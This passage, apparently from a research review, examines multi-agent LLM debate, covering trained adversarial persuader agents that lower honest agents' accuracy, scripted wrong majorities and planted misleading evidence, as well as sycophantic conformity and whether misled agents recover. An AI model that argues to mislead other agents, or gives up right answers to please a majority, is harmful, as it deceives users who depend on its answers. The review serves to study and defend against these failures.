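| Trained by Bozdag and colleagues | 42.8% |
| Trained by Ju and colleagues | 25.4% |

The honest agents and the questions are the same in every row, so the differences must come from the adversaries. The older style of attack still lowers a recent model's accuracy by 11 to 13 points. Bozdag and colleagues' persuader lowers it by 26, although it has only about a third as many parameters as the agents it misled. This fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that general ability adds little to persuasion, since this persuader differed in having practiced the task. The adversary that Ju and colleagues trained against groups of this kind did the most harm, leaving the honest agents with barely a quarter of their answers right.

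These losses may be larger than an ordinary group's, because one of the three honest agents had instructions to be suggestible. The effectiveness of the adversary that Ju and colleagues trained also varied by model. In the number game, it was the strongest attacker against four of the six other models they tried, but it had no effect on Google's Gemma 3 12B. So recent models aren't necessarily resistant, nor are small ones necessarily easy to mislead.

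Small changes to an adversary's instructions seem to matter much less than training. Nilayam and colleagues tried four adversaries of varying sophistication and found no consistent difference in how much harm they did. They point out that all four made errors an honest agent could check, so the results provide little evidence about more deceptive arguments.

Recovery would be easiest to observe under strong persuasion, because many agents abandon the right answer. But Ju and colleagues report accuracy only at the end of a short debate. An agent that switched to the wrong answer in the last exchange had no chance to switch back, and the figures don't separate such agents from those that switched earlier and stayed with it.

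### One model with very different results

GPT-4o's results in several of these tests depended heavily on the circumstances of the debate. Its honest agents lost little accuracy in the 2024 experiment, and in *MADBench* very few of its initially correct agents switched to a wrong answer. In *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025), however, a persuader argued with a single copy of GPT-4o over three turns. Averaged over seven styles of persuasion, the model's accuracy on MMLU-Pro fell from 55.85% to 27.32%, and it abandoned 51% of its initially correct answers.

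The last test had harder questions, so GPT-4o was probably less confident in its answers and easier to persuade. It also debated the persuader alone, whereas in the other two tests each GPT-4o agent was joined by at least one honest agent that might defend the right answer. In *MADBench*, GPT-4o agents could also consult documents between their first and second answers.

The number of turns probably contributed as well. In each of the three rounds, the listener could either see through the persuader's argument or give in, and GPT-4o had lost about half of its right answers by the end. But the tests differ in their questions, the other participants and the length of the exchange, so they can't show how much each contributed.

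## Once a model has changed its answer, does it change back?

Researchers who study debates without an adversary have tracked answers more closely than those who study attacks. They found that groups settle early and that later rounds change little, although the majority sometimes switches from a wrong answer to the right one. But none of these studies reports how many agents returned to a right answer after giving it up, so the 2024 claim that models do not switch back has not been tested directly.

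Recovery should be easier in an ordinary debate, because no agent is told to keep arguing for a wrong answer. If models rarely recover there, they are unlikely to recover often when an adversary takes part.

### Twelve rounds with and without communication

Batra and colleagues ran the longest of these debates, in which three copies of one model exchanged answers for twelve rounds. They tested three small models on 600 questions about knowledge, moral judgment and safety, and ran a reflection control of the same length.

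| | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 4 E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No answer change after round 1, debate | 90% | 70% | 88% |
| No answer change after round 1, reflection | 80% | 14% | 67% |
| Unanimous in round 12, debate | 98.9% | 93.8% | 97.5% |
| Unanimous in round 12, reflection | 36.8% | 35.9% | 35.4% |

The first two rows give the share of groups in which no agent changed its answer after round 1. The last two rows cover only contested questions, on which the three agents did not all agree in round 0.

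Communication made the groups more stable, but how much more depended on the model. Qwen's groups mostly kept their answers even without it, presumably because many of the questions were easy, so debate accounts for only about 10 points of the 90%. Among Llama's groups, 86% had at least one agent that changed its answer after round 1 when the agents worked alone, but only 30% did in debate. So Llama can change an answer late in a run, but in debate it mostly didn't. Some of that stability was useful, since Llama's accuracy fell when its agents revised alone.

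The debating groups' results changed by only about half a percentage point between rounds 6 and 11, although the agents wrote roughly eight million tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) over that period. Qwen's replies grew by an average of 224 characters between rounds 1 and 11 in debate, but shrank by 69 when its agents worked alone. In a pilot for *When Order Matters* (2026) on 50 difficult science questions, agreement and accuracy had both largely levelled off by round 4.

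Agents also seldom switched in the two-agent debates of *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026), choosing a different option in only 4.1% to 5.2% of the sampled turns. The switches mostly followed an objection. When an agent strongly agreed with the other's objection, it switched every time if the two were the same model or came from the same family, and 55% of the time if they came from different families. An agent almost never switched after the other had strongly agreed with it. The study didn't control who objected, so it can't show what caused the switches. Still, the pattern fits the stability of unanimous groups, in which nobody objects.

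Recovery takes two changes of answer, so the second can't come before round 2. Only 10% of Qwen groups, 30% of Llama groups and 12% of Gemma groups changed at all in round 2 or later, so at most those shares can have recovered.

But these are shares of all groups, while a recovery rate covers only the agents that left a right answer. If agents left a right answer in only 5% of the Qwen groups, all of them could have returned to it without exceeding the ceiling. The groups that stopped changing don't show whether agents recover either, because many of them must have been right from the start, and a group that has found the right answer should keep it.

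### What happens to a wrong majority

In shorter, three-round runs, Batra and colleagues looked separately at groups whose majority was wrong in round 0. For both Qwen and Llama, 76% of these groups were unanimous on that wrong answer after debate, compared with 54% of the Qwen groups and 43% of the Llama groups in the reflection control.

Most agents in these groups were wrong from the start, so they had no right answer to return to. The exception is a third agent that started with the right answer and then switched to the other two agents' answer. The published figures don't show how many agents did this, or whether any of them switched back to the right answer at any point before the end.

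When a group began with a two-to-one split and ended unanimous, it usually settled on the majority's answer, in 76% of cases for Qwen, 73% for Llama and 83% for Gemma. For Qwen and Gemma, the majority's answer prevailed about equally often in groups that ended right and in groups that ended wrong, so debate seems to have favoured the more popular answer whether or not it was correct. Correctness mattered a little more in Llama's groups, where 36% of those that ended right had overturned the initial majority, compared with 20% of those that ended wrong.

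Debate raised accuracy by about one point for Qwen and Gemma compared with a vote over the first answers, while Llama's gain could be due to chance. But unanimous wrong answers were 3.1 to 7.4 points more common after debate than after reflection. Both results can hold because when a third agent joins a wrong majority of two, no one is left who disagrees, but the outcome of the vote stays the same.

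After twelve rounds, 40.0% of Qwen's debating groups had reached a wrong consensus on contested questions that had a reference answer, compared with 20.9% in the control. These percentages are imprecise because they come from only about 45 groups. The control's figure is also lower partly because only about a third of its groups reached any consensus. Neither percentage measures how often agents failed to return to a correct answer, since at least one agent in each of these groups was wrong to begin with.

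### How many independent opinions remain

A majority vote can correct an error only if the agents make different errors. Three agents that are always right together and wrong together are worth no more than one. Batra and colleagues express this as a number of effective independent voters:

*n* = 3 / (1 + 2*r*)

Here *r* is the correlation between the agents' correctness. It is 0 if an agent is equally likely to be right whether another is right or wrong, and 1 if all three are always right or wrong together.

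The formula comes from comparing the variances of two averages. Each agent scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and *v* is the variance of one agent's score. The average of *n* independent scores has variance *v*/*n*. The average of three correlated scores has variance *v*(1 + 2*r*)/3, because each score also varies with the other two. Setting these variances equal and solving for *n* gives the number of independent agents whose average would vary as much as that of the actual three.

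After three rounds of debate, *n* was 1.07 for all three models, so 1 + 2*r* = 3/1.07, or about 2.80, and the correlation *r* is about 0.90. In the control, *n* ranged from 1.27 to 1.62, which gives correlations from about 0.68 down to 0.43. Even in the control, *n* was well below three voters, mainly because the same questions are hard for every copy of a model.

To reduce the effect of difficulty, Batra and colleagues repeated the calculation for contested questions only. The debating groups had between 1.51 and 1.87 effective voters after the first exchange, but between 1.02 and 1.07 after twelve rounds, so by then a vote among the three agents added almost nothing to any one agent's answer. The agents that revised alone still had between 1.70 and 2.10.

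This measure doesn't show whether the agents agree on right answers or wrong ones. If all three agents are right on 90 questions and wrong on the other 10, *r* and *n* are both 1, as they are if all three are right on 10 and wrong on 90. Recovery can even lower *n*, because an agent that returns to the right answer the other two already hold makes the group unanimous, as does an agent that gives in to a wrong majority.

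### Majorities that turn wrong and majorities that turn right

In *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate*, Li, Liu and Yuen (2026) sorted changes of answer by direction in 6,925 debates on MMLU-Pro questions. Each debate had three copies of one model, which answered independently in round 0 and then went through three rounds of exchange. They call a debate a collapse when a right majority in round 0 has become a wrong one by round 3, and a correction when a wrong majority has become a right one.

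They found 253 collapses. The majority first turned wrong in round 1 in 149 cases (58.9%), in round 2 in 47 (18.6%) and in round 3 in 57 (22.5%). So 104 groups still had a correct majority after round 1 and lost it later. Stopping the debate after round 1 would have kept those correct answers, but it would also have missed any later corrections.

The count leaves out recovery. If a majority turns wrong in round 1 and is right again in round 3, Li and colleagues class it as preserved, together with majorities that never changed. They mention that some majorities that were wrong in round 1 later became right, but they don't say how many, and some of those may have been wrong from the start.

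Another analysis by Li and colleagues puts loose limits on how many groups change back. Using 1,255 recorded debates, they calculated what would have happened if the program had restored the initial majority answer whenever the majority changed in round 1. The majority changed in 23.2% of the debates, or about 291. Restoring the initial answer would have prevented 74 collapses from right to wrong and cancelled 56 corrections. In the other 161 or so, it would not have affected whether the group was right.

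Those 161 must include every majority that left the right answer in round 1 and had returned to it by the end, but also every majority that began wrong and ended wrong. Of the 235 right majorities that turned wrong in round 1, anywhere from zero to 161 (about 69%) could therefore have recovered. Li and colleagues have released round-by-round data for the 6,925 debates, so someone could count the recoveries without running new debates.

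Five commercial models were also tested with a fourth round, on about 200 questions each. Of 782 majorities that were right at the start, five were wrong after round 3 and nine after round 4. None of the five models had fewer of these wrong majorities after round 4 than after round 3, but the numbers are small, and a few majorities could have recovered while others became wrong.

Wrong majorities can be corrected, however. In 6,525 debates among models that Li and colleagues ran themselves, there were 804 corrections and 251 collapses. More than half of the corrections, 461, came from Qwen3-4B, a small model whose initial majority was right on only 45.3% of the questions, leaving many errors to correct. Always keeping the initial majority's answer would have lowered accuracy across these debates by 8.5 points.

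Other agents may account for only part of such corrections. In a follow-up with twelve combinations of model and test, Li and colleagues compared debate with private revision, their form of reflection control. Debate was 1.44 to 4.81 points more accurate when a tied vote counted as wrong. When a tie that included the right answer earned partial credit, the results ranged from a 0.38-point lead for private revision to a 1.62-point lead for debate. Much of debate's advantage therefore came from settling ties.

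In one of their runs, gains and losses nearly cancelled out. With GLM-4.6, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, accuracy on 200 questions went from 76.0% to 75.5%. Debate turned 6 of the 152 correct majority answers wrong and 5 of the 48 wrong ones right.

How often models change their answers does not indicate whether the changes are for the better. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B changed their answers during debate at almost the same rate, but Sonnet's groups lost 2.15% of their correct majorities and Llama's lost 8.46%. Models that reason at length before answering also changed both from right to wrong and from wrong to right in all eleven settings that Li and colleagues tried. When OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b spent more effort on reasoning, its groups lost 2.2% of their correct majorities instead of 3.1%, but they also corrected only 12.2% of the wrong ones instead of 16.0%.

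### Individual agents

In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) measured changes in individual agents' answers, rather than majority answers, in groups of ten copies of a small model. Each debate had three rounds, a first answer followed by two exchanges. The agents answered school mathematics problems with unusually large numbers (GSM-Hard) and questions from difficult MMLU subjects such as college physics and formal logic (MMLU-Hard).

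| Model and questions | Right answers given up | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM-Hard | 6.9% | 18.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MMLU-Hard | 12.9% | 18.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM-Hard | 10.9% | 8.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU-Hard | 21.4% | 15.8% |
| Ministral 3 8B, MMLU-Hard | 14.8% | 17.7% |

Each percentage is the chance that an agent changes its answer in this way from one round to the next. A Qwen agent with a wrong answer was more likely to switch to the right one than a Qwen agent with the right answer was to switch to a wrong one. The opposite was true for Llama.

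The table omits Ministral's result on GSM-Hard, where agents apparently gave up 70.0% of their right answers, because many of those answers may have been cut off rather than abandoned. Replies were limited to 350 tokens, and reading nine other answers made Ministral's replies longer. Under the same limit on MMLU-Hard, 82.2% of its answers were unusable, mostly because the text was cut off. Bertalanič and Fortuna raised the limit for MMLU-Hard but not for GSM-Hard.

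Bertalanič and Fortuna call the last column a recovery rate, but it covers every wrong agent, including those that had never been right, so it doesn't show how many returned to a right answer. For example, about 19 of every 100 wrong Qwen agents on MMLU-Hard give the right answer in the next round. If 20 of those 100 had been right earlier, all 19 could be among the 20, or none could. An agent that found the right answer once can probably find it again, but it has also just read the arguments that led it away, and it is hard to guess which effect is stronger.

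They also recorded whether at least one of the ten agents had the right answer to each problem, which bears more directly on the question. On GSM-Hard, Qwen's debating groups had at least one right answer on 39.7% of problems in round 1, 66.3% in round 2 and 64.5% in round 3. When the agents revised alone, the shares were 39.7%, 70.0% and 70.3%. So between rounds 2 and 3, Qwen's debating groups went from having a right answer to having none on more problems than the reverse. The drop is small, and Llama's groups showed a slight rise instead, from 48.3% to 48.7%.

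The losses were much larger for Ministral, though the same doubt about the token limit applies. In 100 cases, its agents solved a GSM-Hard problem by revising alone but got it wrong after two exchanges of debate. At least one agent had the right answer in the first round of debate in 96 of these cases, and a majority did in 56. These cases show that a group can abandon a right answer that most of its agents held, but not how often this happens, because Bertalanič and Fortuna selected only cases where debate failed.

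Wynn and colleagues tracked answer changes in groups of three agents drawn from GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Some groups mixed different models, and others used identical ones. In both the first and second exchanges, more answers changed from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Some agents that had kept their right answers in the first exchange abandoned them in the second. An agent was most likely to abandon a right answer when no other agent shared it. Telling the agents that they would earn a payoff for correct answers did not reliably help, and in many cases more right answers turned wrong.

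Whether right-to-wrong changes outnumber wrong-to-right ones depends heavily on how many answers are right to begin with. If 240 of 300 answers are right and agents give up 10% of them, the group loses 24. If they correct 20% of the 60 wrong answers, it gains only 12. The group loses twice as many right answers as it gains, even though each wrong answer is twice as likely to change as each right one. Wynn and colleagues' result therefore explains why accuracy often fell, but it doesn't establish that wrong answers are harder to leave than right ones. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) found that agents in the minority kept a right answer more readily than they corrected a wrong one.

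The effect of debate also depended on the questions. After debate, the accuracy of a group of one Llama and two Mistral agents fell from 40.0% to 28.0% on MMLU but rose from 61.0% to 64.8% on school mathematics. This may be partly because an error in a calculation is easier to point out than a wrong belief about a fact.

### The nearest thing to a count of returns

The figures closest to a recovery rate are for whole teams and come from an experiment in which the misleading material was in the evidence rather than in another agent's argument.

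In *The One-Pixel of Reasoning* (2026), GPT-5.6 Luna and two smaller models answered medical and cybersecurity questions from written evidence. The researchers chose cases that all three models had answered correctly, added a sentence that made Luna change its answer, and gave the altered evidence to all three. They then selected 232 cases in which the team's vote was now wrong and 232 in which it was still right. In each case, they let the models read one another's answers and revise once.

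| Team's vote with the altered evidence | Right after one exchange | Wrong after one exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong (232 cases) | 11 | 221 |
| Right (232 cases) | 177 | 55 |

Only 11 of the wrong teams (4.7%) returned to the right answer, while 23.7% of the right teams lost it. Every model had answered correctly with the original evidence, so those 11 teams returned to an answer their members had been able to find.

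In other respects, the test differs from recovery in a debate. The models answered the original and altered versions separately, so none could look back at its earlier right answer. The teams also had only one exchange, so a model that needed a second to reconsider didn't get one. The misleading sentence did stay in the evidence while they revised, much as an adversary stays in a debate and repeats its case. In the 83 cybersecurity cases where the vote was wrong, all three models had started with the same wrong answer. Three of those teams still reached the right answer, even though no model had started out arguing for it.

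## Why does a model keep the answer it has adopted?

Debating agents seldom change their answers after the first exchange or two. Part of the reason seems to be that each model gives extra weight to text under its own name and often settles on an answer before it writes any reasoning. The rest comes from the group, because each agent that switches to a wrong answer leaves one fewer arguing for the right one.

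Most of the experiments behind these explanations stop at an agent's first change of answer. They help explain why a model gives in, but the reasons it then keeps the new answer are largely inferred. *Silent Dissent* (Ni and Zou, 2026) is an exception, since it followed 49 copies of one small model that gave in to a wrong majority in each of three rounds.

### The weight of a model's own answer

The responses that an agent reads before it revises have headings that show which one is its own. Batra and colleagues tested whether the heading over a response matters apart from its wording. Just before an agent first read a disagreeing peer, they swapped the two responses without changing the wording of either. The peer's text appeared under the heading for the agent's own latest opinion, and the agent's text under the peer's heading.

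The effect was measured in logits, the raw scores that a model gives to each possible next token before it converts them into probabilities. The difference between two tokens' logits is the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so increasing the difference by one logit multiplies that ratio by about 2.7.

The swap moved the decision towards the text under the agent's own heading by 0.75 logits in Qwen3.5-9B, 1.09 in Llama 3.1 8B and 1.30 in Gemma 4 E4B. For a model evenly split between two answers, those shifts would raise the probability of the favoured answer from 50% to 68%, 75% and 79%. Moving the agent's own slot from after the peers' responses to before them shifted the decision by at most about 0.03 logits.

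Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, found a similar preference by hiding a model's first answers from it. They asked Gemma 3 12B two-option questions about the latitude of cities, then let it answer again with advice attributed to a second model, whose answers and stated accuracy the researchers had made up. Averaged over all kinds of advice, Gemma changed 13.1% of its first answers when they were shown and 32.5% when they were replaced with "xx". When the advice contradicted its first answer, the figures were 39.2% and 85.0%.

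The effect disappeared when the prompt attributed the first answer to a different model. Gemma then changed 33.2% of the answers it could see and 31.3% of those it could not see. This fits the result of the heading swap, because in both experiments the preference followed the stated author of an answer.

Ni and Zou found that a model's preference for its own earlier answer can determine whether it resists a majority. After a model answered a question correctly, three scripted agents all gave the same wrong answer. Qwen3.5-4B switched to the wrong answer on 8% of questions when its own answer was visible and on 89% when the researchers hid it. Hiding the answer also raised the rate from 39% to 73% for Qwen3.6-27B and from 25% to 36% for Gemma 4 E4B, but lowered it from 90% to 71% for Llama 3.1 8B.

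In these comparisons, the model was keeping its first answer. When an agent switches to a wrong answer, that answer becomes its own, and the same preference should then make recovery harder. A control experiment by Kumaran and colleagues comes closest to testing this. They asked a model which of two numbers was even, then showed it the wrong number as its own earlier answer. The model dropped that answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when it was shown its real answer, which was right.

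A model will usually abandon an obvious mistake, even one presented as its own answer. The model in this test still kept the wrong number in a quarter of cases, which is striking for so easy a task, although some of the advice may have supported that number. The test also differs importantly from lock-in because the model had never been argued into the answer it saw. The figure might be very different on harder questions, where a persuaded agent can't easily check itself.

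### Disagreement counts for more than agreement

Models tend to keep their own answers, and that tendency alone would make switching rare. Kumaran and colleagues found that models also overreact to advice that contradicts their answers.

They compared each change in a model's confidence with the change that Bayes' rule prescribes. Suppose a model is 80% sure of answer b, and an adviser that is right 70% of the time chooses a. The probability of b should become

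(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.63

which is a fall of 17 points. With its first answer hidden, Gemma 3 12B's confidence fell on average 2.58 times as far as the rule prescribes. In this example, a fall of that size would leave b at about 37% and make a the favourite. Supporting advice, by contrast, raised its confidence by only about 1.1 times the proper amount. GPT-4o showed the same imbalance, with ratios of 2.44 and 1.08. It also got little protection from seeing its own answer, since it gave in to opposing advice 83.8% of the time with the answer in view and 87.9% without.

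On a two-option question, an adviser that is right half the time provides no information. Yet when such an adviser disagreed with Gemma, and Gemma couldn't see its own first answer, Gemma changed its answer about half the time on questions where it had been 77% confident.

This oversensitivity helps explain why an agent first switches to the wrong answer, but it should also make the agent less likely to keep that answer while somebody still argues for the right one, because the agent should overreact to that objection too. Once nobody objects, only its preference for its own answer remains. If both tendencies carry over to longer debates, a misled agent is easiest to correct early, before the others have adopted its answer. Kumaran and colleagues gave their models only two turns, so their results can't confirm this.

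A persuaded model may also be very sure of its new answer. In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026), models that had switched from a right answer to a wrong one gave the new answer an average probability of 0.92. *Conformity in Large Language Models* (2024) found that a model's initial confidence on a question was a good predictor of whether it would give way to a majority. Together, these results suggest that a misled agent could be as hard to persuade as one that was sure from the start. But the researchers measured the 0.92 while the text that had caused the switch was still in the context, and the figure might fall quickly once another agent objected.

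### Answers settled before any reasoning

An agent's written reasoning may come too late to affect its choice. Batra and colleagues took responses in which a model changed its answer, cut off the reasoning at various points and made the model answer immediately from what remained. When they removed all the reasoning, the model had read the others' messages but written nothing. The table gives the share of changes in which the model, without any reasoning, already chose the answer it gave in the full response.

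| | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 4 E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 65.4% | 52.4% | 48.5% |
| Reflection control | 22.3% | 35.4% | 12.6% |

In debate, roughly half to two-thirds of the answer changes happened before the agent began writing. In those cases, the agent may have used its later reasoning to justify a choice rather than to reach it. In the reflection control, most changes happened only as the model wrote.

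Two checks on Qwen make the result harder to interpret. When neutral filler of the same length replaced the reasoning, the gap between debate and reflection was still 47 points. When Qwen's reasoning about a different question replaced it, the gap shrank to less than 5 points, mostly because the reflection figure rose to 48.0%. The early answer therefore depends partly on the kind of text just before it, and not only on what the model had decided.

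*Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) describes a similar pattern in one of Anthropic's Haiku models. Under pressure from a fairly confident opinion, 98% of its replies that showed no reasoning changed the answer. The model also abandoned right answers more often than wrong ones, by 16.5 percentage points, which is worse for recovery than the reverse. But when the same model faced only a bare expression of doubt, it gave up wrong answers more often than right ones, and Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 did so even when the opinion sounded confident.

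Batra and colleagues also examined a sample of agents that kept their answers. In 97% to 99% of these cases, the model already chose the same answer before writing anything. Some of these agents may have been keeping a wrong answer they had adopted a round earlier, but the figures don't separate them from the rest. If they behave like the rest, an agent's next answer depends mainly on what it reads, and another round of reasoning will seldom return it to the correct answer unless the messages change.

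Reasoning still has some effect. Between a third and a half of the changes in debate had not yet been made at the start, and Zhao and colleagues found that models were harder to persuade when reasoning was switched on.

### How one flip changes what everyone reads

In this example, two honest agents debate an adversary, and both honest agents begin with the right answer. Agent 1 adopts the adversary's answer in round 1 and agent 2 does so in round 2, as in the buffer-overflow debate. The table shows which answers each honest agent sees when it writes, if the program passes on only the latest responses.

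| Writing in | Agent 1 reads | Agent 2 reads |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | own: right; agent 2: right; adversary: wrong | own: right; agent 1: right; adversary: wrong |
| Round 2 | own: wrong; agent 2: right; adversary: wrong | own: right; agent 1: wrong; adversary: wrong |
| Round 3 | own: wrong; agent 2: wrong; adversary: wrong | own: wrong; agent 1: wrong; adversary: wrong |

When agent 1 switches to the wrong answer, the count both honest agents see changes from two-to-one for the right answer to two-to-one against it. Agent 1 has its best chance to recover in round 2, while agent 2 is still defending the right answer. By round 3, no message in either agent's context argues for the right answer, so an agent could recover only by working it out again despite everything it reads.

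Keeping the whole debate in context delays this but doesn't prevent it. Before round 3, the context holds nine responses, three of them right: both honest agents' first answers and agent 2's second. Every later round adds three wrong ones. By the eighth exchange, the agents would be reading 24 responses, with only three right, all from the start of the debate.

*Not All Flips Are Conformity* gives some idea of how much the balance of right and wrong answers matters. It showed GPT-4o the answers of four other agents and controlled how many were right.

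| Right answers among the four | GPT-4o's accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5.6% |
| 1 | 14.0% |
| 2 | 61.2% |
| 3 | 89.2% |

One defender of the right answer raised accuracy by 8 points, and adding a second raised it by another 47. An honest agent left alone with the right answer may therefore do little to bring back those that have switched. However, these were single exchanges with made-up answers, and the model had not first been persuaded to abandon the right answer.

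An agent that switches does harm through its vote and also through the new argument it writes. Batra and colleagues found that in Qwen3.5-9B, the other agents' answers alone moved the decision by 0.59 logits, while their reasoning without the answers moved it by 1.31. Reasoning also accounted for most of the influence in Gemma.

*Not All Flips Are Conformity* varied the argument given for a wrong answer. On questions chosen because GPT-4o seemed easy to mislead, GPT-4o adopted the wrong answer in 64.4% of cases when it was stated alone and in 87.0% when it came with a plausible, specific argument. The rate rose from 20.0% to 37.2% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and from 23.4% to 54.4% for Qwen3-Plus. Compared with the answer alone, adding text that only looked like reasoning, with nothing specific to the question, raised the rate to 78.2% for GPT-4o and 36.4% for Qwen3-Plus but lowered it to 11.8%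 for DeepSeek. For Qwen3-Plus, simply claiming that the answer was correct had about the same effect as this text (37.8%).

New supporters also seem to matter more than repetition. In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, a wrong answer attributed to no speaker moved the models in 91.6% of cases when it appeared once and 74.7% when it appeared six times. A wrong answer moved them in 51.3% of cases when it came from one named speaker and 62.7% when it came from six different speakers. If debates work the same way, an adversary gains little by repeating itself, and the pressure increases mainly when honest agents adopt its answer.

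This explains how a group could become stuck, and it fits the finding that few debating groups changed any answer after round 1. But none of these experiments had anyone defend the right answer again to an agent that had already switched to the wrong one, so they don't show whether such an agent stays wrong because nobody contradicts it or would stay wrong anyway.

### Changes that no other agent caused

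*Not All Flips Are Conformity* measures how often answers change without any persuasion. Five copies of GPT-4o answered MMLU-Pro questions, and the study examined the 1,040 questions on which they disagreed. Each copy then answered again from the same starting point under separate conditions, including one in which it reconsidered alone and one in which it read the other copies' answers without their reasoning.

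The agents changed 37% of their answers when they reconsidered alone and 46.9% when they could read the others' answers. However, 55.1% of the changes made after reading the others' answers came from agents that had also changed when they reconsidered alone, though not always to the same answer. The other agents still had some influence, since 29.3% of the agents that had kept their answer when they reconsidered alone switched to another agent's answer after reading it.

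Some of the instability comes from ordinary variation between runs, and some comes from the wording of the request. On a set of difficult science questions, GPT-4o's answers to three identical requests differed in 22.4% of comparisons. When the model started from a fixed earlier answer, it changed 8.8% of its answers after a neutral request to answer again and 16.7% after an explicit request to reconsider. The rates also vary greatly between models. On MMLU-Pro, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 11.9% of its answers when it reconsidered alone, and Qwen3-Plus changed 74.1%.

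Random variation may lead an agent to leave a right answer, but it should also sometimes carry the agent back, so it can't explain why the agent stays with a wrong one. It might even favour recovery. The published counts imply that the GPT-4o agents reconsidering alone changed about 24% of their right answers and 45% of their wrong ones, and about half of the changes from a wrong answer led to the right one. If agents talked into a wrong answer changed it as often, many would leave it within a few rounds. For them to keep it, something in the debate must make them less likely to change. Both the agreement of the other agents and the model's preference for its own answer could have this effect.

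### Is the original answer lost?

A model that keeps a wrong answer may no longer be able to reach the right one, or it may still be working towards the right answer internally while stating a different one. Ni and Zou examined the internals of four models to find out which.

Ni and Zou used questions with an unstated middle step. To name the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands, a model has to identify the country as Spain, then its capital as Madrid. The scripted agents all answered Rome, and no message in the conversation mentioned Spain. As the model began its second answer, Ni and Zou examined its internal state with the Jacobian lens, a method that estimates which words an intermediate state is likely to lead to. They recorded how often the middle step ranked among the top 100 tokens in the model's vocabulary and subtracted the same figure for an unrelated entity.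 A score of zero means that the correct middle step ranked in the top 100 no more often than the unrelated entity.

The table gives the scores of agents that had answered correctly and then given in to three scripted agents, with 95% intervals.

| Model | Own earlier answer in view | Own earlier answer hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.85 (0.78 to 0.92) | 0.43 (0.40 to 0.47) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.22 (0.17 to 0.28) | 0.29 (0.24 to 0.34) |
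| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.24 (0.18 to 0.30) | 0.37 (0.31 to 0.42) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.03 (0.02 to 0.05) | 0.25 (0.22 to 0.29) |

Every interval excludes zero, though Llama's score with its answer in view is negligible. Ni and Zou fixed the hypotheses and the parts of each network to examine before collecting the test data. However, the size of the scores depends on the cut-off. With the top 10 tokens instead of the top 100, the first column falls to 0.12 for Qwen3.5-4B and to zero for the other three models.

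The agents may not have kept the premise from their first answer. Models that had not answered before the scripted agents spoke also showed the premise when they gave in, so a model can derive it from the question while stating the majority's answer. This is evidence about a step in a calculation, which Ni and Zou avoid calling a belief.

A low score doesn't show that the premise is gone, either. The models had just answered correctly, but when a coordinator ordered them to report the wrong answer regardless of their own conclusions, the score fell to 0.25 in Qwen3.5-4B and to 0.04 or less in the others. A model that has been told what to answer may not do the calculation.

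Ni and Zou also ran ordinary debates among three copies of each model. On facts that the models knew, only Llama had enough agents for the analysis, with 29 that had switched from a right answer to another agent's wrong one. These agents scored 0.20 (0.11 to 0.32), well above Llama's score with scripted agents. But in round 1, a vote over the answers favoured by the internal readings was no more accurate than a vote over the stated answers for any of the four models.

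In these debates, the accuracy of Qwen3.6-27B's stated vote fell from 78% in round 1 to 30% in round 2, while the vote over its internal readings stayed at 66% or more. Of 648 agents that were right in round 1, 414 switched to an answer that no other agent had given in that round, and only two adopted another agent's answer. Ni and Zou could not explain the fall, but it shows that a group can lose right answers over several rounds without any agent persuading another.

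The closest evidence to a direct test of lock-in comes from the 49 agents that gave in repeatedly. These were copies of Qwen3.5-4B, facing scripted agents that asserted the wrong answer in each of three rounds, with a one-line summary of each earlier round. Their score fell from 0.86 in round 1 to 0.54 (0.47 to 0.62) in round 3, so the premise had weakened but was still clearly present. An agent can therefore keep giving a wrong answer while retaining the premise it needs to find the right one. Because Ni and Zou selected agents that gave in every time, the result can't be used to estimate how often agents return to the right answer.

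Ni and Zou then tried to restore the right answer by adding the direction for the original middle step to the model's internal state. In Qwen3.5-4B, this restored the first answer in 41% of cases (29% to 54%), compared with 8% (4% to 19%) when they added the direction for an unrelated entity. In Qwen3.6-27B, the figures were 19% (14% to 25%) and 9% (5% to 14%), a much less certain difference. These tests were exploratory, and they chose the strength of the intervention after seeing which worked best.

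The same intervention had no effect in Gemma or Llama, even though Gemma's premise was about as easy to read as Qwen3.6-27B's. Ni and Zou point out that pushing in one direction at one position may miss the way a model uses the information. Adding the direction for the right answer itself worked in all four models, but that amounts to supplying the answer, which no agent does in a debate that has reached a wrong consensus.

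## What does a simple model of repeated rounds predict?

In each round, some agents correct wrong answers and others give up right ones, so whether another round helps depends on how often each happens. If agents rarely correct wrong answers, more rounds usually make the group less accurate. An adversary that never changes its position also pushes honest agents toward wrong answers. The numbers in this section are illustrative unless they come from a named study.

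### Two rates

Suppose that in each exchange a right answer becomes wrong with probability *p*, and a wrong answer becomes right with probability *q*. If a share *a* of the agents is right now, the share after the next exchange is

*a*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *a*)*q*

The exchange raises accuracy only if the gains exceed the losses:

*q*(1 − *a*) > *p* × *a*

At an accuracy of 80%, there are four right agents for every wrong one, so *q* must be more than four times *p*.

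If the rates stay constant, accuracy approaches *q*/(*p* + *q*), the level at which gains and losses balance. Each exchange multiplies the remaining distance by 1 − *p* − *q*. Here are two groups that both start at 80%:

| Exchanges | *p* = 0.15, *q* = 0.02 | *p* = 0.05, *q* = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% |
| 1 | 68% | 82% |
| 3 | 51% | 84% |
| 9 | 25% | 86% |
| Long run | 12% | 86% |

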